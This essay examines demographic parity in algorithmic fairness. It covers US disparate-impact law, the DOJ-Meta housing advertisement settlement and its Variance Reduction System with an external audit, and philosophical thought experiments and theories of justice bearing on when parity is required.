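Unlike the Title VI regulations, disparate-impact liability in employment is part of a statute, so an agency can't repeal it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Workers can still sue, though employers can use the opinion's arguments in court. Ogletree Deakins advises employers that rescinding the Guidelines would leave disparate-impact liability in place but remove the accepted method of defending against it. Courts might keep using the Guidelines' standards to judge tests even after the EEOC abandoned them.

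A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, under which employers keep the data needed to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. This could affect the doctrine more than the loss of the four-fifths rule would. The annual workforce reports can't replace these records because they count employees rather than applicants. Without a count of who applied, neither a rejected applicant nor an employer can show whether selection rates differed.

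State and city laws also remain, and some have become stricter. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if they didn't intend it.

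## Housing advertisements: equal exposure as an engineering target

The US government got Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to build nearly equal rates of exposure to housing advertisements into its software. This goes further than employment law, where an employer can try to justify unequal selection rates. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. The two sides filed a settlement the same day, and a court approved it on 27 June.

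In its complaint, the department alleged that Meta had let advertisers use characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose who could see a housing advertisement. It also alleged that Meta had offered a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and that the tool's algorithm could take those characteristics into account. Meta's delivery algorithms, according to the complaint, relied partly on the same characteristics to decide which targeted users would receive the advertisement. The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stop using the lookalike tool for housing, and build what became the Variance Reduction System.

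The system addresses the allegation about delivery, which can hold even if the advertiser isn't prejudiced. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that earlier audits found Meta delivered housing and job advertisements unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser had targeted a balanced audience.

### How the system compares audiences

An advertisement's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The system compares this audience with the people who saw the advertisement, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Users report their sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The system doesn't measure religion, disability or family status, although the Fair Housing Act covers them too.

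The comparison counts views, which advertisers call impressions. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) weights each eligible user by the number of advertisements that person saw in the last 30 days. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible, and the women saw 60,000 advertisements while the men saw 40,000. The target is then for women to receive 60% of the housing advertisement's impressions. Out of 5,000 impressions, women should get 3,000 and men 2,000, which is 5% of the number of advertisements each group saw. This gives demographic parity per advertisement seen but not per person, because women get three views each on average and men get two.

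The gap between the target and the actual delivery is called the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women received 72% of the impressions in the example instead of 60%, the variance would be ½ × (12% + 12%), or 12%. At least that share of impressions would have to move from women to men to meet the target.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system narrows this gap. Whenever Meta can show a user an advertisement, it runs an auction, and the advertisement with the highest total value wins. An advertisement's total value is its bid times the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, plus a quality score. Suppose an apartment advertisement has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta estimates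 a 2% chance of a click from one user and a 1% chance from another. Its total values are 0.25 and 0.15. If the best rival has a total value of 0.20 in both auctions, only the first user sees the apartment advertisement. The system can multiply the bid for the second user by 1.6, which raises the total value to 0.21, enough to win. It can also lower bids for users in a group that is getting too many impressions.

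The part of the system that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, but not the user's race or sex. Presumably this works because the summary contains clues to group membership, which here help to close the gap. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, 2023) reports that the system significantly improved the fairness measure once it covered all US housing advertisements.

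### Targets and reported compliance

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced an agreement with Meta on how many housing advertisements must have a variance of no more than 10%, and how many must have a variance of no more than 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, checks the results with the department's consent. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

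| Share of advertisements within the limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Reported | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

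Meta met every target. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the match offers limited reassurance because both came from impression counts that Meta supplied. Guidehouse tested the method of calculation on artificial data but ran no advertisements of its own.

The limits still allow large differences in exposure. If two groups have equal eligible shares, a variance of 10% allows a split of 60 to 40, so one group's exposure is 0.67 times the other's, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A variance of 5% allows 55 to 45, a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. An advertisement can also comply while excluding a small group entirely. If black users account for 10% of the eligible impressions and receive none, the variance is exactly 10%, which is within the limit. The system also puts everyone who isn't black, Hispanic or white into one category, so an advertisement could reach some of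 the people in it and miss the rest, much as in subset targeting.

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. Unless the court extended it, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system, and it is unclear whether Meta still does. ConductAtlas's comparison of policy pages (2026) indicates that Meta still had special rules for housing advertisements in late August, but such rules date from 2019, so they don't show that Meta still runs the system.

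### Why parity suits advertisements

A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, and a court at least has arrest records, but nobody has a comparable record of who "deserved" to see an apartment advertisement. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require such a record, so a regulator who wanted to use them would need a substitute, and the obvious one is clicks.

Clicks are a poor measure of who is interested in housing. People can click only on advertisements they have seen, so a group that rarely saw housing advertisements in the past has had little chance to show interest. A difference in average click rates is also very weak evidence about any individual. Suppose 2% of group A and 1% of group B would click on an advertisement, each group has 10,000 people, and the advertiser can afford to reach 10,000 in total. If Meta can't tell people apart within a group, it gets the most clicks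 by showing the advertisement only to group A. It then reaches 200 interested people and 9,800 who aren't interested, and misses all 100 interested people in group B.

Under demographic parity, Meta would show the advertisement to 5,000 people in each group and reach 150 interested people, 100 in group A and 50 in group B. The advertiser loses a quarter of its clicks, but everyone in both groups, interested or not, now has a 50% chance of seeing the advertisement, so equalized odds also holds. Selection within each group is random, which is tolerable for distributing information, though it would be a bad way to decide who gets a loan.

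Even the objection about perfectly accurate decisions has less force here. If Meta knew exactly who was interested, it could show the advertisement to the 200 interested people in group A and the 100 in group B, then add 100 uninterested people from group B to satisfy parity. The advertiser would pay for 100 wasted views, but nobody would go to jail or default on a loan, and no interested person would miss the advertisement.

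Parity still allows the random-assignment loophole. For example, Meta's predictions could identify people about to move house in group A but be close to guesswork in group B. The baseline also depends on the advertiser's targeting. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white area, the eligible audience is mostly white, and the people who see the ad will be too. This is a form of conditional parity, with the advertiser's choice of audience as the condition, so the restrictions on targeting matter as much as the system.

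### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system, using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same advertisement twice, once with the label "housing", which they inferred would switch the system on, and once without. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected that, with the system off, the hair product advertisement would be shown mostly to black women and the golf advertisement mostly to white men.

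The researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences of 30,000 people with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so for the racial comparisons they selected black people from some parts of the state and white people from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Six advertisements, two characteristics and three audiences for each combination made 36 pairs.

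The system did reduce variance. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured gender, the gender variance was already below 5% without the system, leaving little to correct.

Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's own figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average delivery of the advertisements with the system switched on as their benchmark. This weakens the result, because the benchmark partly assumes that the system works. But the benchmark was 42% black and 58% white, and the audience that Meta had matched to real accounts was about 43% black and 57% white. This match makes the finding much more credible.

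Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, where the settlement sets no targets. The system had a much weaker effect there. Black users made up 43–44% of the audience for the hair advertisement when it had the housing label, 55–60% when it had an employment or credit label, and 60–65% when it had no label.

With the system on, the average number of different people who saw an advertisement fell by 9.82%, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. At that rate, $20 that used to reach 1,000 people would reach about 900. The compliance measure covers only how impressions are divided between groups, so it can improve while fewer people see an advertisement for a home. Guidehouse receives no information about costs, so it couldn't have noticed the increase.

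These were small advertisements in one state, and none was for housing. The two versions in each pair went to different audiences to stop them competing with each other. The housing label might also affect delivery in other ways. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for a large landlord's campaign.

### Meeting the target without its purpose

Counting impressions instead of people also makes it possible to comply without reaching more people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen the advertisement. Showing an advertisement again to someone who has already ignored it may be the easiest way to add impressions in a group that is short of them. Imana and colleagues propose measuring variance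 by the number of different people reached.

The targets also give an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet them without adjusting the largest advertisements. To estimate how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 32,900 political advertisements with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The 10% target for race allows 19% of advertisements to miss the limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of the sample's impressions.

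Nothing in the audit suggests that Meta does this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since compliance was higher among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than among all those with at least 300. But a threshold of 1,000 is too low to show what happens to an advertisement with a million. Separate targets for small, medium and large advertisements would resolve the question, and Guidehouse already has the impression counts needed to check them.

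### Levelling down

A platform can also close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the group that was seeing it more. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell make a general argument against this in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). Most fairness measures record only the difference between groups, so harming the better-off group improves the measure as much as helping the other group. If a scan detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a developer can equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness methods often work this way, or by making every group worse off, and that developers rarely measure or report enough to justify the harm. Philosophers call this kind of argument the levelling-down objection to equality, and it applies equally to the bank that achieved parity by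 refusing good borrowers in group A.

The audit's clearest evidence comes from the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement when the system was on. In another, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other made no comparable gain. Six pairs are a small sample, and missing a shampoo advertisement harms few people, but nothing in the settlement would prevent the same result for an apartment advertisement.

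But a fall in the total isn't always levelling down. Suppose an advertiser has $20, the two groups have equal eligible shares, every view reaches a different person, and a view costs 1 cent in group A and 2 cents in group B.

| Delivery | Group A | Group B | Total reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | $20.00 |
| Equal reach, same prices | 667 | 667 | about 1,333 | $20.00 |
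| Equal reach, prices up by half | 444 | 444 | about 889 | $20.00 |
| Equal reach, total not allowed to fall | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | $22.50 |

With equal reach at the same prices, fewer people see the advertisement overall, but 167 more people in group B do, so a defender of parity can reasonably accept the trade-off. If the system also raises prices by half, fewer people in both groups see the advertisement than before. The variance is zero in both cases, so they score the same on the compliance measure.

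Whether group B loses in the second case depends on what the advertisement offers. Only one household can rent an apartment. Group B makes up a third of the people who see the advertisement when there is no rule, and half when reach is equal. If viewers are equally likely to apply and the landlord chooses fairly, the chance that someone in group B gets the apartment rises from a third to a half, even though fewer of its members know about it. The settlement's definition of housing advertisements also includes mortgages and home insurance, where one customer's gain needn't be another's loss. For those, 56 people in group B miss an offer, and the objection applies in full.

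The reply to levelling down is to require a minimum level of access as well as parity. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves propose minimum rates that a system must achieve for every group. Imana and colleagues suggest that the system shouldn't reduce an advertisement's total impressions. They cite simulations by Joachim Baumann and colleagues in which fairness rules for advertising risked levelling down unless the total couldn't fall. The last row of the table applies this condition to the number of people reached. Both groups do better than they would at the higher prices, and group B still makes up half of the viewers, so there is no reason to prefer the levelled-down version for either the apartment or the mortgage.

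The minimum costs money, in this case $2.50. Imana and colleagues want Meta to share such costs with advertisers, for example by changing how it sets prices for this kind of advertisement. A minimum on the total doesn't protect everyone either, since group A still falls from 1,000 people to 750. To guarantee that neither group lost anything, somebody would have to pay for 1,000 views in each group, which costs $30, half as much again as the original budget. (Meta does provide access of another sort through a public library of active housing advertisements, which the settlement required it to maintain, but that helps only people who think to look there.)

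Some of the loss in the audit was avoidable without extra money. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for black men, black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with a single campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure, however. The comparison was also with Meta's system rather than with no rule, so it doesn't show that parity adds no cost. The method openly sorts people by race and sex, which housing advertisers can't do under the settlement, so Meta would have to do it for them. Now that the federal government has turned against race-conscious remedies, a company might well prefer a costlier system that never handles an individual's race directly.

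## Thought experiments: does the cause of the difference decide?

Defenders of demographic parity often point to the cause of a difference between groups. For example, if the police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, equal selection rates may correct for distorted arrest records. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a general rule about which causes justify parity. They test proposed rules on imaginary cases because real ones usually mix several causes.

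### Two assumptions about what the data show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate what a decision-maker wants to know about people (the construct space), what it can observe (the observed space) and what it decides (the decision space). They call them spaces because they measure how far apart people are in each. For example, a college may want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. It can't observe grit, so it relies on answers to a survey, and then admits or rejects each applicant.

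Nobody can check directly how well a survey captures grit, so the college must make an assumption. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the survey largely preserves the differences between applicants, so those with similar scores have similar amounts of grit. Under "We're All Equal", every group has nearly the same distribution of grit, so a large gap between groups' scores must come from the survey. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "We're All Equal". On this reading, the groups may really differ in grit, but the college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school.

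The assumption "We're All Equal" supports demographic parity. If the groups are almost identical in grit, and parity makes the college's decisions about them almost identical too, the whole process has hardly changed how the groups compare, however badly the survey distorted the comparison in between. Under "What You See Is What You Get", Friedler and colleagues consider parity unfair and recommend treating similar people similarly instead.

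A biased test is not enough to justify parity. Suppose group B scores 10 points lower than group A on an admissions test.

| True gap in ability | If the college uses raw scores | If the college removes the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Group B is 10 points worse off than it should be | Correct |
| 5 points | Group B is 5 points worse off | Group A is 5 points worse off |
| 10 points | Correct | Group A is 10 points worse off |

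In the middle row the test is biased and the groups also differ, so both policies are wrong by the same amount. The college should add five points to group B's scores, but to do that it needs to know the size of the bias as well as its direction.

In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) object that nobody can know anything about the construct space. They also doubt that decision-makers always want to measure something hidden. A bank may care whether people repay and have no interest in a deeper quality called creditworthiness. Poe and El Mestari think supporters of parity should openly admit that parity reduces accuracy, instead of calling a real difference in repayment a bias.

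They are right that people often assume "We're All Equal" without evidence. But "unknowable" is too strong, since surveys of crime victims, for instance, provide some evidence about offending that doesn't depend on arrests. Their complaint about accuracy also doesn't apply to the moral reading, since people who hold it accept that the groups differ.

### From potential to ability

Hertweck and colleagues use their distinction between inborn potential and developed ability to separate the two readings of "We're All Equal", that groups are equal in ability or that they are equal only in potential. They call whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias", a neutral term that covers both injustice and harmless differences.

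The argument for correcting the resulting gap is that applicants shouldn't suffer for things they aren't responsible for. An applicant isn't responsible for a test that underrates her, or for growing up too poor to take an unpaid internship. If parity is the right response to the bad test, it seems to be the right response to the poverty too. This suggests requiring demographic parity if and only if the groups started with equal potential and the gap comes from measurement error or injustice.

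Hertweck and colleagues note that the comparison is imperfect. An applicant whom a test underrates can also complain on grounds of merit, because she is as good at the job as someone who scored higher, but an applicant who never developed the skill can't. An employer who believes in rewarding merit could therefore accept parity as a remedy for bad tests but not for poverty.

The rule also needs a theory of which differences are unjust. The usual example of a just difference is one that comes from people's own choices, but this is easier to accept for individuals than for groups. If two groups have equal potential and one makes worse choices on average, something outside its members' control has probably influenced those choices. If only choice can justify inequality, then the rule requires parity almost everywhere. To avoid this, one has to hold that some unchosen advantages are fair, as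 in the earlier example of parents who read to their children.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, also ties the choice of criterion to the cause. In his example of women borrowers, the gap in repayment records may come from bank clerks' leniency toward men or from single parenthood among women. Binns suggests demographic parity if the bank concludes that unjust social structures explain the gap, and calibration, which leaves the difference in place, if it concludes that personal choices do.

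The bank could reach the same results by comparing individuals. For example, a college that thinks adversity lowers one group's entrance exam scores by 100 points can treat a score of 1500 from that group like a score of 1600 from anyone else. With either method, a man may lose a loan to a woman with a worse record. In Binns's view, the man has no complaint unless he disputes the bank's explanation of the gap. Binns therefore sees the supposed conflict between individual and group fairness as a disagreement about causes.

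This is persuasive about where the disagreement lies, but it treats two different explanations alike. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women have good records. If the clerks caused the gap, ten women with bad records are as reliable as men with good ones, and the bank loses nothing by lending to them. If single parenthood caused it, those ten women are more likely to miss payments, and a default could leave them worse off than a refusal. Both causes may be unjust, but a loan with flexible payment dates would probably help the single parents more than an equal approval rate would.

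Whether a gap exists also needs checking. Binns used a German credit dataset in which women had good records less often than men, a disparity he puts at 11%. By contrast, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the average credit scores of male and female borrowers in its data, although the men took out larger loans and borrowed a larger share of the property's value.

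### An unjust disease and a perfect test

Hertweck and colleagues then rejected their own rule, using two counterexamples. In one, a painful disorder that shortens life can develop before birth. Two groups, green and orange, would have the same risk if they lived in the same conditions. But because employers discriminate against green women, these women can afford to live only near chemical factories, and breathing the pollution during pregnancy makes the disorder more likely. A treatment during pregnancy cures it, but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month for life. Doctors have a test that predicts the disorder perfectly.

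Both of the rule's conditions hold, since the groups had equal potential and injustice caused the gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and the disorder affects 30 green children and 10 orange ones. The doctors treat exactly those 40. To satisfy demographic parity, they would have to treat 20 healthy orange children, who would get migraines with no benefit, or leave 20 sick green children untreated, or do some of each.

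None of these changes would benefit anyone. Every child who needs the treatment already gets it and every child who doesn't need it avoids the migraines, so no individual has a reason to ask for a different decision. This argument doesn't depend on adding up benefits across people, which many philosophers distrust because it can justify sacrificing a few people to benefit many. The green families can still rightly object that discrimination and pollution have made their children three times as likely to have the disorder, but treating different children wouldn't fix that.

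One might object that the example works only because the treatment is bad for most people, whereas everybody wants a job or a university place. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many of the goods in this debate, including loans, are bad for some recipients. A student may struggle at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a longer record. This answer is partly right, but an applicant who narrowly misses out on a job would usually have liked to have it. When people compete for something, parity does benefit somebody, so the example no longer settles the question.

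The example also works with an imperfect test. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients severe side effects. Minority patients are more likely to get them, because researchers tested the drug mostly on other people. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, while a treated patient loses 0.8 with side effects and nothing without them. Treatment is therefore worthwhile for anyone with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly those patients.

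To equalise treatment rates, the hospital could start treating minority patients who have only a 40% chance of avoiding side effects, which would raise their expected loss from 0.4 to 0.48. Or it could turn away majority patients who have a 60% chance, which would raise theirs from 0.32 to 0.4. Both groups could end up worse off, even though the difference between them arguably began with an unfair choice of research subjects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, reports further cases in which rules meant to improve fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

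Parity also gives a bad result in the disorder example when medicine is scarce. With only enough for 20 children, parity would give ten courses to each group, curing all ten sick orange children but only a third of the sick green ones. Giving each sick child an equal chance would cure about 15 green children and five orange ones. So parity would favour the group that had suffered no injustice. Equal opportunity, which compares only the children who have the disorder, gives a much better result.

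### Rescue drones

Hertweck and colleagues use the other counterexample to argue that parity can be required even when nobody has caused an injustice. After a flood, a computer model determines where to send rescue drones. Most orange people live in a crowded city and most green people in the suburbs. They live apart only because both groups mildly prefer neighbours like themselves, which can separate groups over time without any discrimination. A drone is more likely to find someone to rescue where more people live, so a model designed to save as many lives as possible sends most drones to the city. The example supposes that this makes an orange person ten times as likely to be saved as a green person.

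Suppose the flood strands 1,000 orange people in the city and 1,000 green people in the suburbs, and there is time for 120 flights. Each suburban flight saves one person. The first 100 city flights save two people each, and later ones save fewer than one on average.

| Aim | Flights to city | Flights to suburbs | Orange people saved | Green people saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 100 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
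| Give everyone at least a 5% chance | 70 | 50 | 140 | 50 | 190 |
| Send equal numbers of flights | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Give everyone an equal chance | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Hertweck and colleagues argue that equal chances are fairer, because everyone needs rescuing equally and nobody should be more likely to die for having settled in a less crowded place. The drone model also predicts how many people live nearby, which gives no one a stronger claim to be saved, whereas an employer predicts how well an applicant would do the job, which may strengthen that person's claim to it.

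The last column raises the obvious objection to equal chances. Moving from the first row to the last saves 60 more green people but lets 120 more orange people die. Hertweck and colleagues accept that the number of lives matters and recommend a compromise between saving more people and equalising their chances. They also admit that this example is less conclusive than the one about the disorder. If fairness is one consideration among several, it can count in favour of equal chances even though the rescuers should stop well short of providing them.

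The unfairness may have nothing to do with the groups. Suppose half of each group lived in the city and half in the suburbs. The plan that saves the most lives would then rescue 110 people from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But someone in the suburbs would still have a 2% chance of rescue, compared with 20% in the city. If people in the suburbs had a complaint when the groups lived apart, they seem to have the same complaint now, even though the plan violated parity only in the earlier case.

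A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari may answer this question. They consider a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in every respect that could justify unequal outcomes have different prospects depending on a socially significant but morally arbitrary trait, such as race. Under this principle, the plan that saves the most lives is unfair when the groups live apart, but not when they are mixed. A supporter would have to explain why a difference in survival matters more when it follows racial lines. One plausible reason is that a group whose members die ten times as often may come to believe that the authorities value their lives less, whatever the model was designed to do.

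The table also shows that "the favourable outcome" can be ambiguous. The third row satisfies parity if the outcome is a flight, because both groups get 60, but fails if the outcome is being rescued, because orange people are twice as likely to survive. A regulator who checked only where the drones went would miss the difference in survival.

### People, coins and rooms

Even if both counterexamples succeed, demographic parity may be necessary in some circumstances. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fair prediction never requires it. In his example, each person receives a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Someone reads each label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

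In Hedden's example, 12 people in room A have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. Hedden assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| **Selection rate** (predictions of heads) | 60% | 50% |
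| **True positive rate** | 90% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 60% |
| Average chance on the labels | 50% | 50% |

The method seems perfectly fair. It ignores which room people are in, uses the only relevant information and treats identical coins the same way. No other method would predict better. Yet it satisfies only calibration among the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, and violates the other ten, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The familiar objection that even perfect predictions violate demographic parity applies only when base rates differ. In this example the base rates are equal, but the method still violates demographic parity because the coins in room A are easier to predict.

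Hedden limits his conclusion to whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group. He accepts that people can use a fair prediction to make unfair decisions, and that violating one of the ten criteria can be evidence of another problem, such as a model that relies on race.

In the main reply, *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) point out that Hedden's predictions use information about one person's own coin, whereas most predictions about people use data on other people who resemble them. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that isn't necessary for coins may still be necessary for loans or parole. A bank has no label showing an applicant's chance of repaying, so it has to decide which past borrowers she resembles, and it may do this worse for some groups than for others.

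Hedden partly anticipates this. In another version, he takes real people and any well-calibrated prediction about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, and assigns the people to rooms at random. Selection rates may again differ between the rooms, but nobody has suffered because of their room. This version answers the worry about coins, but a randomly assigned room still can't have affected anyone's schooling or income, whereas race and sex can. Hedden acknowledges this difference between rooms and social groups and says that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't always necessary.

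He is right about that, but a defender of parity can make a narrower claim. Baumann and colleagues apply fairness criteria only to groups that matter socially and that have some influence on the prediction or the outcome. The rooms meet neither condition, so unequal selection rates between them are no objection to a criterion restricted in this way. That criterion may still fail in other cases, such as the fetal disorder example.

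Another response is to accept the coin example and look for a group criterion that it doesn't refute, such as Benjamin Eva's base rate tracking, which requires gaps in average scores to match gaps in base rates. The example meets this criterion because the average chance and the base rate are both 50% in each room (last row of the table). Eva argues that group criteria are at least as good as individual ones at diagnosing bias, so someone who rejects demographic parity can still compare groups.

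Suppose everyone for whom the predictor chose heads won a prize. People in room A would win more often, but Hedden thinks that adding payoffs would create no unfairness based on rooms. This seems right, because everyone had the same 55% chance of a prize before the coins and rooms were assigned. Someone who got a poor coin could still complain of bad luck, but people in both rooms could make that complaint.

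### What theories of justice say about parity

Baumann and colleagues offer a way to compare the moral views behind these arguments. They break every group criterion into four choices: what counts as a benefit, which groups to compare, who has a claim to the benefit, and what pattern the distribution should follow. Demographic parity assumes that a positive decision is worth the same to everybody, that everyone has an equally strong claim to it, and that the groups should benefit equally. Equal opportunity limits the claim to some people, which in lending means those who would repay.

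Luck egalitarians, who accept only inequalities for which people are responsible, support parity when a gap comes from bad measurement or from an upbringing that nobody chose. They could also support it when groups differ in inborn talent, whereas the rule about equal potential would not. Critics reply that the distinction between choice and luck is an unreliable guide to fairness. Someone who gives up a well-paid career to look after a relative chooses freely, but it may still be wrong to let them end up much poorer.

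Followers of the philosopher John Rawls accept some inequalities that come from talent and motivation, provided that the social class people are born into does not influence the result and the system as a whole gives the worst-off as much as possible. A Rawlsian can therefore agree with a luck egalitarian that poverty makes a hiring gap unjust, but disagree about a gap that comes from inborn ability. Hertweck and colleagues think American society today would count as very unjust under both theories.

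Neither theory leads directly to parity between men and women, or between racial groups, because both are about how each person started out. Equal selection rates may benefit a woman from a rich family and do nothing for a man from a poor one. Binns describes demographic parity as easy to apply when a decision-maker uses the difference in base rates as a rough measure of discrimination. This practical argument for parity is weaker where the decision-maker could measure disadvantage directly, for instance by parents' income.

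People who hold different theories would also choose different rows of the drone table. A luck egalitarian who thinks people shouldn't be held responsible for where they live will prefer equal chances. So will someone who applies Rawls's concern for the worst-off to the rescue, because 8% is the best chance the rescuers can guarantee to both groups (though Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society). The two would disagree about a new plan that raised the chances to 15% in the city and 9% in the suburbs. This plan violates parity, but it is better for the worst-off because even the suburbs gain.

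Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off group. Each flight moved from the city to the suburbs saves one more green person and two fewer orange people. Prioritarians would therefore choose the plan that saves the most lives if a green life counts for less than twice as much as an orange one, and equal chances if it counts for more. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach some minimum. If the minimum is 5%, they would choose the second row.

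The decision is harder for someone who weighs individual claims against each other. Equal chances would raise a green person's chance of rescue by six percentage points and lower an orange person's by twelve. The orange person has the stronger claim if strength depends on how much someone stands to lose, but the green person does if it depends on how badly off someone would otherwise be, because a 2% chance is worse than an 8% chance. The fetal disorder doesn't raise this difficulty, since nobody has a claim to a different decision.

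Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, rejects the idea that justice consists in equalising some statistic. She argues that most of the prominent criteria equalise a form of accuracy, which is unsatisfactory for courts. She instead proposes relational equality, which means that people relate to one another as equals. On such a view, equal detention rates might be a sign of respect or mean nothing, depending on how the court treats people.

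### Who should correct an injustice

Even if injustice caused a gap, a particular bank or employer may not have to close it. Binns raises this question and leaves it open. He also asks whether a decision-maker should have the power to choose the assumptions, since a bank that decides which inequalities are unjust is making a political judgement about its customers.

The example of women borrowers suggests a partial answer. If the bank's clerks treated men more leniently, the bank created the distortion and should correct it. But the bank didn't make women more likely to be single parents. Refusing them credit could still make their situation worse, which gives the bank some reason to act, but the government could help more directly by paying for childcare. The men who would lose loans under parity didn't cause the problem either. Such a man can agree with the bank about the cause and still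 ask why he should lose a loan to remedy it, so Binns is too quick to say that he must dispute the explanation.

Hedden compares the problem to charging drivers to enter a busy city. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A city could exempt poor drivers, which would bring some of the traffic back. He thinks it would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for people on low incomes. In the same way, a government could keep an accurate prediction and address inequality through taxes, reparations or reform of the courts. It could also keep the prediction and change the decision, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

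But the tax cut may never come. Hedden admits that the best remedies are often politically impossible, and that a company selling software or a local authority using it has no power to enact them. In some of these cases, he thinks the company or authority should modify a fair prediction, or stop using it, to avoid harming a disadvantaged group. He suggests that public bodies may have stricter duties than private ones. In practice, he is therefore closer to parity's defenders than one might expect from his argument about coins. He denies that fairness itself requires equal selection rates, but he would allow an institution to pursue them for the sake of a more equal society if they would help.

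Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that the debate should be about the organisations that use it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* gives a more specific reason to doubt this relationship. Rejected applicants from a group with larger loans relative to the value of their homes typically need a bigger increase in income, or a bigger cut in borrowing, to be approved. The gap can remain large even when a bank satisfies demographic parity by approving each group at the same rate.

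Narayanan's argument is more convincing for loans than for detention. After approval, a loan's effect on the borrower still depends on the interest rate, the repayment terms and what the money pays for. When a judge follows a risk score and detains someone before trial, most of the harm comes directly from that decision.
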